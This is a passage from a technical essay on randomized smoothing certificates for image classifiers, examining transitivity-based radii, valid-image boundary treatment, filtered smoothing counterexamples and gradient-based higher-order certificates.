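Suppose r₁, d and σ are all 1. The Lipschitz property alone allows any r₂ up to 2. For example, r₂ = 1.6 would give a union radius of √(1.6² − 1) ≈ 1.249. But q is 0.159 at x₁, so it must be at least 0.607 × 0.159 ≈ 0.096 at the other two points. This limits r₂ to about 1.303 and the union radius to about 0.836.

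One classifier comes close to this limit. It assigns the other class to a strip 0.4 wide centred on x₁, and A everywhere else. Most noisy copies of x₁ land outside the strip, so the smoothed label at x₁ is still A and r₁ is about 1. At the points one unit from x₁ on either side of the strip, the radius is about 1.300, and the union radius is 0.83.

Unequal radii leave some room for improvement, but not for a half-space. There, the balls around points in front of and behind x₁ touch the boundary at the same point as x₁'s own ball, and the formula gives exactly r″ = r₁. If the other class instead fills only the slab 1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 3, with σ = 1 and x₁ at the origin, the quantities are as follows.

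| Centre | Probability of the other class | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|
| x₂, at z₁ = −0.3 | 0.0963 | 1.30283 |
| x₁, at z₁ = 0 | 0.1573 | 1.00559 |
| x₃, at z₁ = 0.3 | 0.2385 | 0.71115 |

The two outer balls give r″² = (1.30283² + 0.71115²)/2 − 0.3² ≈ 1.01154, so r″ is about 1.00575, only 0.00016 larger than the exact radius. The smoothed label stays the same to a distance of 1.067, so the two balls close about 0.25% of the gap between the exact radius and that distance.

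For a fixed probability at x₁, the largest pairs of radii occur when the other class fills a slab across the line, or a half-space. This follows from applying the half-space argument from the first section to a weighted sum of the probabilities at x₂ and x₃. We can therefore look for larger gains by varying the slab and the distances. With the other class at 2 ≤ z₁ ≤ 3 and the balls at ∓1, the radius rises from 2.026 to 2.031, a gain of 0.27 per cent. In this example the other class wins at most 38 per cent of the votes at any point, so the smoothed label never changes, and the two balls recover almost none of what the certificate misses.

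The gain can exceed 1 per cent if x₂ is so far from the other class that its ball is practically a half-space. With the other class at 1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2, the radius can then rise from 1.099 to 1.114. But x₂ would need a certified radius of many σ, and even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only about 3.8σ.

The two-step search, which chooses x₂ before x₃, misses even the small gains. In the first example, single transitivity at x₂ gives 1.30283 − 0.3 = 1.00283, which is less than r₁, so the search keeps x₂ = x₁ and the second ball has no effect. Only a search over both centres at once could find the improvement.

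Cullen and colleagues used the two-class radius, which averages a term from the winner's probability and a term from the runner-up's. The argument applies to each term separately, and the resulting limit is somewhat less strict when the two terms differ. The limit on a single ball, however, applies equally to both forms of the radius.

### Many balls

With enough balls, transitivity can certify much more than the exact radius, and in one dimension very few are enough. At the centre of the slab with σ = 0.5, the exact radius is 0.845. The balls at z₁ = 0.5 and z₁ = −0.5 each have a radius of 0.497, and together with the central ball they cover everything out to 0.997. The smoothed boundary is very close to 1.0.

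In two dimensions, the same three balls give no improvement, because the side balls don't reach the top and bottom of the central circle. Four extra balls are enough for a radius of 0.9. Two are centered 0.31 above and below the input, where z₁ is still 0 and the radius is still 0.845. Each covers about 140 degrees of the circle of radius 0.9, and the balls at z₁ = ±0.5 cover the remaining two arcs.

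In higher dimensions, a ball of radius r < ρ can cover at most a round cap of the sphere of radius ρ around x₁, whose half-angle θ satisfies sin θ = r/ρ. No ball in the slab has a radius above 0.845, so for ρ = 0.9 the half-angle is at most about 70 degrees. When the dimension is high, a 70-degree cap contains almost none of the sphere's surface, because nearly all of the surface lies close to 90 degrees from any given direction.

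Jenssen, Joos and Perkins (2018) give the size of such a cap in *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*. In d dimensions, its share of the whole surface is approximately

sin^(d−1) θ / (√(2πd) cos θ).

The number of balls is at least the reciprocal of this share. The minimum numbers below are for an input at the centre of the slab, in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

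| Radius wanted | Gain over 0.845 | Largest half-angle of a cap | Balls needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.854 | 1 per cent | 82° | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.887 | 5 per cent | 72° | 5 × 10⁶⁶ |
| 0.900 | 6.5 per cent | 70° | 5 × 10⁸⁵ |

These counts assume that the caps never overlap, which is impossible in a real covering. *Covering spheres with spheres* measures this overlap by the covering's density, which is the number of caps multiplied by the share of the sphere that each one covers. The table corresponds to a density of exactly 1, and real coverings need more. The counts also depend on the slab, where no neighbour has a larger ball than the input. Other classifiers would change the numbers, but the count still grows exponentially with dimension whenever the available balls are smaller than the sphere they have to cover.

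Cullen and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the kissing number, which they considered a serious underestimate of the number of balls required, though in the slab it is a large overestimate. Jenssen and colleagues give formulas for high dimensions that put the kissing number in 3,072 dimensions between about 10¹⁹⁶ and 10³⁷⁴. They also explain why a kissing arrangement has more than enough points to cover a sphere with wide caps. In the largest possible arrangement, caps with a half-angle of 60 degrees around the points of contact must cover the whole sphere, since otherwise another sphere would fit into the gap. A ball can cover a cap that wide if its radius is at least about 0.87 times that of the sphere. The kissing number can be too low only if the available balls are smaller than this, as Cullen and colleagues expected. Either way, it was sensible to stop at two extra balls.

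### Where could the reported 5 per cent come from?

The experiments estimated probabilities by sampling. The search draws new noisy copies at every point and keeps only the largest result as the certificate, so it tends to select estimates that are too high by chance.

With 1,000 copies, these errors are about as large as the reported gain. If p_A = 0.8, for example, the radius is 0.84σ and its standard error is 0.045σ, about 5 per cent of the radius.

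The paper doesn't state how many points the search tries, but the single-transitivity search with the "Approximate" gradient took 8 to 10 times as long as one standard certificate, which suggests roughly nine points. If nine points were equally good, the largest of their estimates would on average be 1.5 standard errors above a typical one, which would look like a gain of about 8 per cent. The estimate at x₁ would be the largest only one time in nine, so the method would appear to improve 89 per cent of images.

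In practice, the points are not equally good, because the distance moved from x₁ is subtracted from the certified radius. At the other extreme, suppose every step has the initial length of 0.01 and the exact radius never increases, so each step loses its full length. With σ = 0.5, keeping the largest estimate would still give an apparent gain of about 3 per cent on average and improve about 53 per cent of images. The reported figures, about 5 per cent and more than 80 per cent of images, lie between these two extremes. The calculation is rough, because it assumes p_A = 0.8 for every image, but it shows that selection alone could produce gains of the reported size.

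Most of the enlarged certificates would still be true. A confidence bound with α = 0.001 subtracts about three standard errors, so an estimate that is 1.5 standard errors too high usually still gives a radius below the exact one. But the search raises the probability of failure. If it tries 20 points, each with a failure probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one bound fails can be as high as 0.02. The search keeps the largest result, so it tends to pick the bounds that failed.

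The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide α by the number of points. For 20 points, each bound would use α = 0.00005. With 800 of 1,000 votes for A, the Clopper–Pearson bound then gives a radius of about 0.67σ instead of 0.70σ, a loss of about 5 per cent. For nine points the loss is about 4 per cent. So the correction could cancel a gain as large as the one reported.

Double transitivity also requires both balls to be valid, so its failure probability is at most the sum of theirs. This bound holds even if the samples are correlated, as Sun and colleagues prove for another pair of sampled certificates.

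In *It's Simplex!*, Cullen and colleagues apply several radius formulas to one set of class probabilities and keep the largest result. They point out that this needs no correction because all the formulas rely on the same confidence bounds, so if those bounds hold, every radius is valid. The transitivity search, by contrast, draws a new sample at every point, and the bounds from each sample can fail separately.

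Several other results fit this explanation. At a fixed radius, the relative error grows with the noise scale: for a radius of 0.4 and 1,000 copies, it is about 6 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 10 per cent at σ = 1.0. This would make apparent gains rise with σ, as the reported ones did. On MNIST at low σ, no variant improved most images. When all the copies agree, the estimate is at its maximum and a new sample can't exceed it. "Full" may have done better than "Approximate" on Tiny-ImageNet because its steadier gradient loses less distance at each step.

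But these patterns also fit the paper's own explanations, which are a stronger runner-up class at high σ and, as Cullen and colleagues suspect for MNIST, a first step that was too long. Selection is therefore only a hypothesis, and at least three other factors may contribute.

One is the boundary treatment, which the headline figures include. It uses information about which inputs are valid, so the limits above don't apply to it. Another is the random vote in "Full", which changes the base classifier. If the standard radii came from ordinary votes, part of the difference could come from the classifiers rather than the certificates. Finally, double transitivity with the two-class radius may have produced some real gains, though the examples above suggest they would be small.

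Later publications don't settle the question. The preprint has not been revised since it was posted on 12 October 2022. Sun and colleagues list the method among alternative certification procedures but don't test it. *It's Simplex!* concentrates on the basic radius formulas and leaves out extensions, partly because of how much computation they require.

The most direct test would be to fix x₂ after the search, discard all the votes that led to it and estimate r₂ from a new batch of samples. The input x₁ would get a new batch of the same size for comparison. Because the new votes had no influence on the choice of x₂, the bound at x₂ can use the original α. Khilji and colleagues' certification algorithm similarly selects a label from one batch and computes all its bounds from another. If selection explains the gain, most of the gain should disappear. Reporting the better of the two new certificates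 would be another selection, so each would have to use α/2.

The new batch need not be large. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) develops confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, they required an average of 531 copies, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. They account for checking one point's votes repeatedly, but not for choosing the best of many points.

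A second test would run the search on a classifier with known probabilities, such as a half-space. There the exact gain from single or double transitivity is zero, so any average improvement the search finds must come from sampling. Repeating the experiment with 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 would also help, because sampling errors would be ten times smaller. A gain due to selection should then shrink to well under 1 per cent, while a gain due to geometry should remain.

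## What is gained by knowing which inputs are valid?

If an attacker must submit a valid image, with every pixel value in range, a certificate has to cover only the valid points around the input. This can enlarge the certificate, sometimes by a lot, without changing the smoothed classifier, but the formula Cullen and colleagues published for it can give a certificate that is too large. One can also apply the limits to the noise by discarding invalid noisy copies, which produces a different classifier.

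### Why only an off-centre ball benefits

The valid images form the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, which has two faces for each pixel, one where the pixel is fully dark and one where it is fully bright.

Cutting off the invalid part of a ball centred on the input x₁ gains nothing. Every point on the ball's surface is r₁ from x₁, so if any of that surface is valid, there are valid uncovered points just beyond r₁.

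The weak point is the point closest to x₁ on the surface of a ball around another point x₂. It is r′ = r₂ − d₂ from x₁, in the direction away from x₂. If the weak point is outside the cube, the attacker can't use it, and the nearest valid uncovered point is further away.

To find that distance, take a face at distance a from x₁ and b from x₂, and suppose that the weak point lies beyond it. Distance from x₁ increases steadily as one moves along the sphere away from the weak point, so the nearest remaining point is where the sphere crosses the face. The ball cuts a smaller ball out of the face, with radius √(r₂² − b²) and its centre directly opposite x₂. The point of the face opposite x₁ is √(d₂² − (b − a)²) from that centre. The difference between these two lengths is the shortest distance along the face to the edge of the smaller ball, and Pythagoras' theorem adds the distance a from x₁ to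 the face:

r̂² = a² + (√(r₂² − b²) − √(d₂² − (b − a)²))².

Cullen and colleagues treat the boundary this way. They compute r̂ for every pixel, using whichever of its two faces is nearer to x₁, and keep the largest value. If x₂ = x₁, then b = a and d₂ = 0, so the formula gives r₁.

Suppose x₁ is 0.1 from a face and has r₁ = 0.3, and x₂ is 0.3 further inward with r₂ = 0.6. The weak point is 0.3 beyond x₁, so it is 0.2 outside the cube. With a = 0.1, b = 0.4 and d₂ = 0.3,

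r̂² = 0.01 + (0.36 − 0.16) = 0.21,

and r̂ is about 0.458, roughly half as large again as r₁.

This gain doesn't depend on sampling luck, unlike the gains from single transitivity. Exact radii are 1-Lipschitz, so r₂ can be at most 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and it reaches 0.6 when class A fills a half-space whose boundary is parallel to the face and 0.2 outside it. Single transitivity then gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is no gain. Every valid image lies in this half-space and so belongs to class A, which means 0.458 is still an underestimate. Moving x₂ to the opposite face would give 0.67.

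The search that Cullen and colleagues use is badly suited to finding such gains, because it maximises r′ before applying the boundary treatment. With exact radii, moving away from x₁ cannot increase r′. Maximising r̂ directly would work better. The extra arithmetic should take almost no time, since certifying a Tiny-ImageNet image with the "Approximate" gradient took 1.13 seconds with or without the boundary treatment.

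### The missing condition

The derivation assumes that the weak point lies beyond the face, but the printed formula requires only that the ball reach the face (r₂ ≥ b). Cullen and colleagues argue that if the ball around x₂ extends outside the cube at all, the nearest valid uncovered point must be further away than r′. This isn't true when the ball leaves the cube on one side and the weak point is on another.

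Two pixels are enough for a counterexample. Let x₁ = (0.45, 0.4), x₂ = (0.55, 0.4) and r₂ = 0.45. The ball extends from 0.10 to 1.00 in the first coordinate and from −0.05 to 0.85 in the second, so it sticks out slightly at the bottom. For the bottom face, a = b = 0.4, and the printed formula gives

√(0.16 + (0.206 − 0.1)²) ≈ 0.414.

But the weak point is (0.10, 0.4), on the left and well inside the cube. The point (0.09, 0.4) is valid, lies outside the ball and is only 0.36 from x₁. If class A consists of all points whose first coordinate exceeds 0.10, the exact radii at x₁ and x₂ are 0.35 and 0.45, and the smoothed label changes at the weak point. The formula therefore certifies a radius that is too large.

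The missing condition is that the weak point,

x₁ + r′(x₁ − x₂)/d₂,

must lie beyond the face in question, which in terms of the distances means r′(b − a)/d₂ > a. In the first example this reads 0.3 > 0.1, and in the counterexample 0 > 0.4. If no face satisfies the condition, the certificate is just r′. If several do, each gives a valid lower bound on the distance, so it is safe to take the largest.

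For real images the error could be substantial. Suppose r₂ = 0.45 at a point 0.05 from x₁, so r′ = 0.40, and the line between the two points changes thousands of pixels by tiny amounts. A mid-grey pixel at brightness level 114 out of 255 is 0.447 from the face where it would be black. The ball reaches that face, and the printed formula returns about 0.447, although the weak point may be a valid image only 0.40 away. The formula therefore cancels most of the 0.05 that transitivity has to subtract, and any neighbour with a slightly larger radius would seem to improve the certificate.

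The paper mentions no further check. It is unclear whether the public code includes one, and this matters because the reported 5 per cent gain includes the boundary treatment.

### Why one face at a time gains little

Even with the condition added, the gain is usually tiny for images because the direction from x₂ to x₁ is spread over many pixels. If it is spread evenly over the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, moving 0.5 along it changes each pixel value by 0.009, or about two brightness levels. The weak point can then fall outside a pixel's valid range only if that pixel is within about two levels of its limit, and even then only slightly.

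Suppose a completely black image has r₁ = 0.5, and brightening every pixel equally, by a little over one level, gives a point x₂ at distance 0.3 with r₂ = 0.8. The weak point is then outside the cube in every coordinate, because it is darker than black. The formula uses only one of the 3,072 faces that the weak point lies beyond, and raises the radius from 0.5 to 0.50003.

Using all the faces together gives a much larger radius. A point z = x₁ + w is inside the ball around x₂ if

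‖w‖² + d₂² + 2d₂ℓ < r₂²,

where ℓ is how far w goes in the direction away from x₂. Without limits on the pixels, ℓ can be as large as ‖w‖, which leads back to r₂ − d₂. With limits, one finds the largest possible ℓ for a given length by shifting all pixels in proportion to that direction and stopping each one at its limit. For the black image, no valid change goes away from x₂ at all, since pixels can only get brighter. So ℓ is never positive, and the certified radius is at least √(0.8² − 0.3²) ≈ 0.742.

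The neighbour's radius doesn't have to grow as fast as the distance to it. In this example, any r₂ above √(0.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.583 would be an improvement. Images with many pixels at their limits, such as handwritten digits on a black background, are most likely to benefit. The gain also requires the nearest change of label to lie in an invalid direction, and Cullen and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

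### Discarding noisy copies

The boundary treatment restricts the images an attacker can submit, but the noisy copies of those images can still land anywhere. A filter restricts the copies instead, keeping only those in a fixed set, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label among them.

Khilji and colleagues distinguish the conditional probability of A, which is the share of retained copies labelled A, from the joint probability, which is the chance that a copy is both retained and labelled A. If a filter discards nine copies out of ten and nine tenths of the retained copies are labelled A, the conditional probability is 0.9 but the joint probability is 0.09.

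The half-space argument behind the standard radius applies to the joint probability that a copy is retained and labelled A, because such copies form a fixed set in input space. The conditional probability that a retained copy is labelled A equals the joint probability divided by the share of copies retained, which also changes as the input moves. Putting a conditional probability into the standard formula gives what can be called the substituted radius, which needs a separate justification.

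For convex retained sets, an existing theorem about distributions at least as concentrated as a Gaussian provides that justification. The one-dimensional case shows why convexity matters. When the input moves slightly, the average of the retained copies moves by that distance times their variance divided by σ². Restricting a Gaussian to an interval reduces its variance, so the average moves less than the input and the standard formula remains safe.

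The theorem covers the cube of valid images. Each pixel value has its own limits, so one can redraw only the noisy values that fall outside them. Discarding every noisy image with an out-of-range value would give exactly the same distribution but would be impractical. With σ = 0.25, even a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image would give a noisy copy with all 3,072 values in range only about once in 10⁶² attempts.

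Clipping instead sets an out-of-range value to the nearest limit. It discards nothing, so it becomes part of the base classifier, and the standard formula applies without a new proof.

### How a filter can break the formula

Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional counterexample with σ = 1. A simple two-class model is more than 90 per cent confident only at points below −1, where it returns the first label, and above 1, where it returns the second. The filter keeps only these confident predictions, so the retained set is two separate tails.

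At x = −0.1, the first label has a conditional probability of about 0.576, which gives a substituted radius of 0.191. But by symmetry, the smoothed label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The radius is too large because the retained copies have a variance of about 2.5 near the middle, so their average moves about 2.5 times as fast as the input.

This can also happen when the retained set is connected. In a second example the set is L-shaped, σ is 0.15, and moving the input by 0.01, which is within the substituted radius, changes the label. Khilji and colleagues verified this case with exact interval arithmetic, so rounding errors can't be responsible.

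They also prove that no formula based only on σ and the conditional probabilities works for all filters. For any conditional probability between one half and 1, they construct a filter for which the label changes arbitrarily close to the input. They do this by moving the two tails outwards and the input towards the middle. For example, with σ = 1 and tails beyond ±10, an input about 0.11 from the change of label has a conditional probability of 0.9, which gives a substituted radius of 1.28.

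### Two certificates that remain valid

The first remedy is to use joint probabilities. Let s_A and s_B be the joint probabilities of the winner and the runner-up. The radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)).

Within this radius, the joint probability of A stays above that of every other class. Dividing these probabilities by the same retained share keeps their order, so the filtered classifier still returns A. This holds for any fixed filter, convex or not, and no larger radius can be certified from s_A and s_B alone. In the confidence-filter example, the radius is exactly 0.1, the true distance.

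The drawback is that discarded copies lower s_A and can shrink the certified radius. When A has nine tenths of the votes but only one copy in ten survives, s_A is 0.09 and s_B is at most 0.01, so the radius can be as small as 0.49σ, compared with a substituted radius of 1.28σ. In practice, one divides the vote counts by the total number of copies drawn, including discarded ones, which requires no extra calls to the model. Khilji and colleagues compute two bounds on the runner-up, one from its own count and one from the copies that were neither discarded nor labelled A, and use the smaller.

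The second remedy uses the conditional probabilities but adds a condition on the spread of the retained copies. Suppose their variance is at most Λσ² in every direction, for every position of the input. Then moving the input by d changes the distribution of retained copies by a limited amount: the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily samples can tell two distributions apart, is at most Λd²/(2σ²). A change of label requires a certain minimum divergence, so the label is constant within

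σ√(−2 ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2√(p_A p_B))/Λ),

where p_A and p_B are conditional probabilities. Rényi divergences, a family of related measures, give similar formulas. One can compute many of them from the same confidence bounds and keep the largest radius without any statistical correction.

This condition can hold where the substituted formula fails. In one example with σ = 1, the filter keeps only points whose second coordinate is between −1 and −0.9 or between 0.9 and 1, and each band has its own label. The second coordinate always lies between −1 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1, and Λ = 1 is safe. For an input 0.1 from the change of label, the substituted radius is 0.119, which is more than the actual distance. The joint-probability radius is 0.041, and the variance-based radius is 0.095.

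The bound on the variance must hold throughout a region around the input, so measuring the variance only at the input isn't enough. Such a bound may be very hard to prove for a filter defined by a neural network's confidence.

This is easy for the cube of valid images, and Λ is then less than 1. With σ = 0.5, the variance of a retained pixel value peaks at 0.29σ², at mid-grey. If p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the best Rényi formula gives a radius of about 0.96, while the standard formula gives 0.64. Much of this gain arises because the noise hides more of the image. Retained copies depend only weakly on the input, so a small change to a mid-grey pixel is as hard to detect as it would be under ordinary noise with σ = 0.93. With the same p_A and p_B, that ordinary noise would certify a radius of 1.19. It may therefore be harder for the classifier to reach p_A = 0.9, and Khilji and colleagues don't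 test this filter on images.

### Results on images

Khilji and colleagues tested two non-convex filters, both with σ = 0.25 and the same trained network. The first measures each noisy copy along one fixed direction in pixel space and keeps it if the result falls in either of two narrow bands. They chose the direction using CIFAR-10 training images, then certified all 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set of the same kind. The bands guarantee Λ = 1, and the filter kept about 43 per cent of copies. The table shows the number of correctly classified images certified at each radius.

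| Method | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, joint probabilities | 725 | 417 | 0 |
| Filtered, variance condition | 892 | 713 | 381 |
| No filter | 948 | 814 | 529 |
| No filter, same number of model calls as filtered | 945 | 806 | 522 |

The variance condition recovers much of what the joint-probability certificate loses. Its figures come from a later analysis of the same votes using Rényi formulas. The original analysis used a weaker formula and certified 829 images at radius 0.2 and none at 0.3. But ordinary smoothing did better than both filtered methods at every radius, even when it made no more calls to the network than they did. The experiment therefore supports the new certificate but gives no reason to use this filter.

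The second filter comes from AuditVotes, a 2026 defence by Yuni Lai and colleagues, whose image version keeps only predictions with a confidence above 0.9. Its released code computes the substituted radius. Khilji and colleagues ran it on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 2,021 images from a newer test set, CIFAR-10.1. At radius 0.5, the substituted formula appeared to certify 60.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 39.2 per cent for ordinary smoothing. With joint probabilities, the figure for the same filtered classifier was 32.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10.1 the three figures were 44.1, 24.0 and 17.5 per cent. On both test sets, the filter appeared to gain about 20 percentage points over ordinary smoothing under the substituted formula, but lost about 7 when joint probabilities were used.

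Khilji and colleagues also attacked the substituted radii directly, because a lower figure from a valid certificate doesn't prove that those radii were wrong. They picked 128 CIFAR-10.1 images without looking at the model's output, searched for changes within the substituted radius that altered the label, and checked each candidate with 250,000 fresh noisy copies of both the original and the changed image. They confirmed 12 such label changes. In one case, "horse" led "deer" by 95 per cent of the filtered classifier's retained votes on the original image. After a change of length 0.467, inside a radius of at least 0.474, "deer" led by 24 per cent.

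The 12 cases prove that the substituted radius can fail on a real network, but they don't measure how often it does. The images weren't a random sample, and the search may have missed other failures. The finding applies only to the image version of AuditVotes, not to its separate certificate for graph data.

Khilji and colleagues then tried nine confidence thresholds, including zero, which discards nothing. They compared the thresholds by joint-probability certified accuracy, averaged over three radii, on 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 test images. Zero did best on those images and again on the other 9,000. They point out that a network trained with such a filter in mind might still benefit from one.

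## What more can be learned by measuring the smoothed classifier in other ways?

Any measurement beyond p_A rules out some of the base classifiers that the standard radius has to allow for, so the certificate has to hold only for the rest. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general scheme in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*.

### Matching every measurement

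Suppose we have measured several properties of the smoothed classifier at x, such as p_A and the direction in which it rises fastest. Many other smoothed classifiers with the same noise would give the same measurements. The certified set consists of the points where all of them return class A. To test a point z, one computes

m(z) = the minimum of h_A(z) over all smoothed classifiers h that match every measurement,

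where h_A(z) is the probability of class A at z. The point is certified if m(z) is above one half. An added measurement leaves fewer classifiers to minimise over, so m(z) can only rise or stay the same, and the certified set can only grow. With p_A as the only measurement, the scheme gives the standard radius.

The minimum is easiest to find when each measurement is the integral of a known function over class A's decision region. For p_A, that function is the noise density around x. By a generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst decision region contains the points where the noise density around z is less than a weighted sum of the measured functions. When p_A is the only measurement, this region is the half-space from the first section. Each further measurement adds a term to the sum, and one chooses the weights so that the region reproduces all the measurements. *Double Sampling Randomized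 Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) writes out this problem for any number of such measurements.

The probability of class A at a nearby point x₂ also has the required form, with the noise density around x₂ as the function, but neither paper uses it. The joint problem requires a single worst-case classifier to match the probabilities at both x₁ and x₂, which a union of the balls around the two points does not.

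In the slab example with σ = 0.5, the standard radius is 0.845 for x₁ at the centre and 0.727 for x₂ at z₁ = 0.25. Along the line through the two points, the union of the balls covers −0.845 to 0.977. The joint certificate reaches almost exactly 1.0 on both sides, because the worst region for a move along this line is the slab itself.

But the ℓ2 radius at x₁ stays at 0.845. A half-space whose boundary is 0.845 from x₁ also produces both probabilities if its perpendicular makes an angle of about 62 degrees with the line between the points. In two or more dimensions, a suitable angle always exists because the two radii cannot differ by more than the distance between the points. So one neighbour's exact probability cannot enlarge the one-class ℓ2 radius.

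A second neighbour at z₁ = −0.25 would raise the joint radius above 0.845, because the radius falls by the same amount on both sides of x₁ and no half-space can produce that pattern. Each such pair still tests only one direction, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. A measurement that constrained all directions at once would be more efficient.

### Adding the gradient

As a neighbour moves towards x₁, the difference between the two probabilities becomes a measurement of slope. Mohapatra and colleagues measure the whole gradient at x, and call the result a first-order certificate. The optimisation problem is

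minimise h_A(z), subject to h_A(x) = p_A and ∇h_A(x) = ∇p_A.

The gradient fits the general form because it is proportional to the sum of the displacements of the noisy copies classified as A, as in the "Approximate" method of Cullen and colleagues. The worst region for a perturbation δ is therefore the set where an exponential function of position, which rises along δ, lies below a linear function. If δ points directly against the gradient, both functions depend on only one coordinate. The exponential then lies below the line only between their two crossings, so the worst region is now a slab instead of a half-space.

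Let w₁ and w₂ be the positions of the slab's two faces in units of σ, measured from x in the direction in which p_A falls fastest. With φ for the standard normal density, the ℓ2 radius R = σr comes from three equations:

Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p_A,

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ‖∇p_A‖,

Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = ½.

The first two equations match the slab to the measured probability and slope. The third gives the distance the noise must move before the slab holds only half of it. (The paper prints the second equation with its left-hand side reversed, which would give a negative radius for a half-space.) At the centre of the example slab the gradient is zero, so w₁ = 2, w₂ = −2 and R is almost exactly 1.0, which means that using the gradient recovers the whole missing 0.155.

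The gain depends on how the measured gradient compares with the steepest one possible for the same p_A, which only a half-space produces. Solving the equations gives the following radii, in units of σ.

| p_A | Steepest gradient (standard radius) | 90 per cent of steepest | 50 per cent of steepest | Zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.253 | 0.272 | 0.389 | 0.681 |
| 0.9 | 1.282 | 1.305 | 1.429 | 1.644 |
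| 0.99 | 2.326 | 2.344 | 2.429 | 2.576 |

A zero gradient more than doubles the certified radius at p_A = 0.6 but adds only 11 per cent at p_A = 0.99. A gradient close to the steepest possible adds little at either value.

### Why other directions gain more

A steep gradient is still informative. If the gradient has the maximum possible length, only a half-space fits the measurements, and the certified set is that entire half-space. The ball around x stops at the boundary, so its radius doesn't change, but every other point on the safe side is now certified.

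In general, the certified set depends only on p_A, the length of the gradient, and the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. It is therefore symmetric about the line through x in the gradient's direction. It extends furthest from x along the gradient and least far in the opposite direction, where its extent equals the ℓ2 radius.

Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that the set is convex. For any z, the worst decision region is convex because it is the set where a convex function lies below a linear one. Smoothing a convex region with Gaussian noise gives a probability, and the points where it exceeds any given threshold also form a convex set. The minimum over all such worst cases has the same property.

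Convexity makes it easier to certify robustness in other norms. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, and the corners of an ℓ1 ball lie along the pixel axes. Because the certified set is convex, it contains the whole ball if it contains the corners. When the gradient is spread over many pixels, each pixel axis is nearly perpendicular to it, and the certified set extends much further along these axes than in the worst direction.

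Suppose a linear classifier's boundary is at distance R from the input, and the direction perpendicular to it is spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The standard ball guarantees an ℓ1 radius of only R, whereas the half-space gives √3072 × R, or about 55R. For an attacker who can change only the red channel, the ℓ2 radius rises from R to √3 × R, or about 1.73R. Real networks aren't linear, so these figures only illustrate the geometry.

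### Estimating the gradient, and the results

Computing the ℓ2 radius requires only a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on the gradient's length. This avoids estimating the gradient itself, which would take a number of noisy copies proportional to the dimension. Mohapatra and colleagues put that number at 10 billion for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image.

They estimate the length alone by dividing the copies into two batches, averaging the gradients in each, and taking the dot product of the two averages. Squaring the length of a single average would add up the errors of all its coordinates. Errors in separate batches are independent, so they cancel on average in the dot product. The remaining error grows with the square root of the dimension.

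They reused the networks of Cohen and colleagues, with 200,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10, 1.25 million on ImageNet, and α = 0.001. They plot certified accuracy as curves but don't tabulate the gains. Certified accuracy clearly improves for the ℓ1 norm and for changes to the red channel, but they call the ℓ2 improvement "marginal". The improved ℓ1 results are still below those of smoothing with uniform noise, though uniform noise does poorly in the ℓ2 norm. Li and colleagues, who compared the same ℓ2 curves with their own, also judge the improvement small, particularly on ImageNet.

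For the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any one coordinate, the method needs the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Estimating that sum still takes many samples. Four million noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image gave a small improvement, and with ordinary sample sizes the ℓ∞ radius is still the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, where d is the number of dimensions.

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the small ℓ2 gain to existing radii being near-optimal, but those radii are near-optimal only among certificates based on p_A alone, and the table above leaves room for larger gains. The gain is small either because real gradients are close to the steepest possible or because the estimates are too imprecise to show otherwise.

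Imprecision explains part of it. With 200,000 copies in two equal batches, their formula cannot push the upper bound on σ‖∇p_A‖ much below 0.041, even if the true gradient is zero. Once p_A exceeds about 0.984, the steepest possible gradient is already smaller than that, so the measurement rules out nothing. First-order certificates therefore can't improve an ℓ2 radius above about 2.1σ at this sample size. On ImageNet, 1.25 million copies give nearly the same limit. This agrees with the curves, which improve mostly at small radii. Mohapatra and colleagues calculated that larger samples would extend the gains to larger radii for the ℓ1 norm.

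### All derivatives at one point

One could also measure second, third and higher derivatives. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that for Gaussian noise, the full set of derivatives at a single point x determines the smoothed classifier everywhere. However irregular the base classifier is, the smoothed probability equals its Taylor series, the infinite sum built from its derivatives at x, and this series converges everywhere. The minimum in the general scheme then runs over only one classifier, so the certified set is exactly the set where class A has a probability above one half.

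Several impossibility results show that randomized smoothing can certify only small ℓ∞ radii in high dimensions unless accuracy falls severely. Those results concern certificates computed from class probabilities at x. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that, because of the theorem, the results can't extend to certificates that use derivatives of every order.

The theorem doesn't provide a practical method. At a CIFAR-10 image, the smoothed classifier has 3,072 first derivatives, about 4.7 million distinct second derivatives and nearly five billion third derivatives. Estimating all the first derivatives takes billions of noisy copies of the image. A few summary numbers, like the length of the gradient, take fewer copies to estimate, but the theorem doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't establish how close a certificate using two or three orders of derivatives would come to the exact region.

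### A second noise distribution

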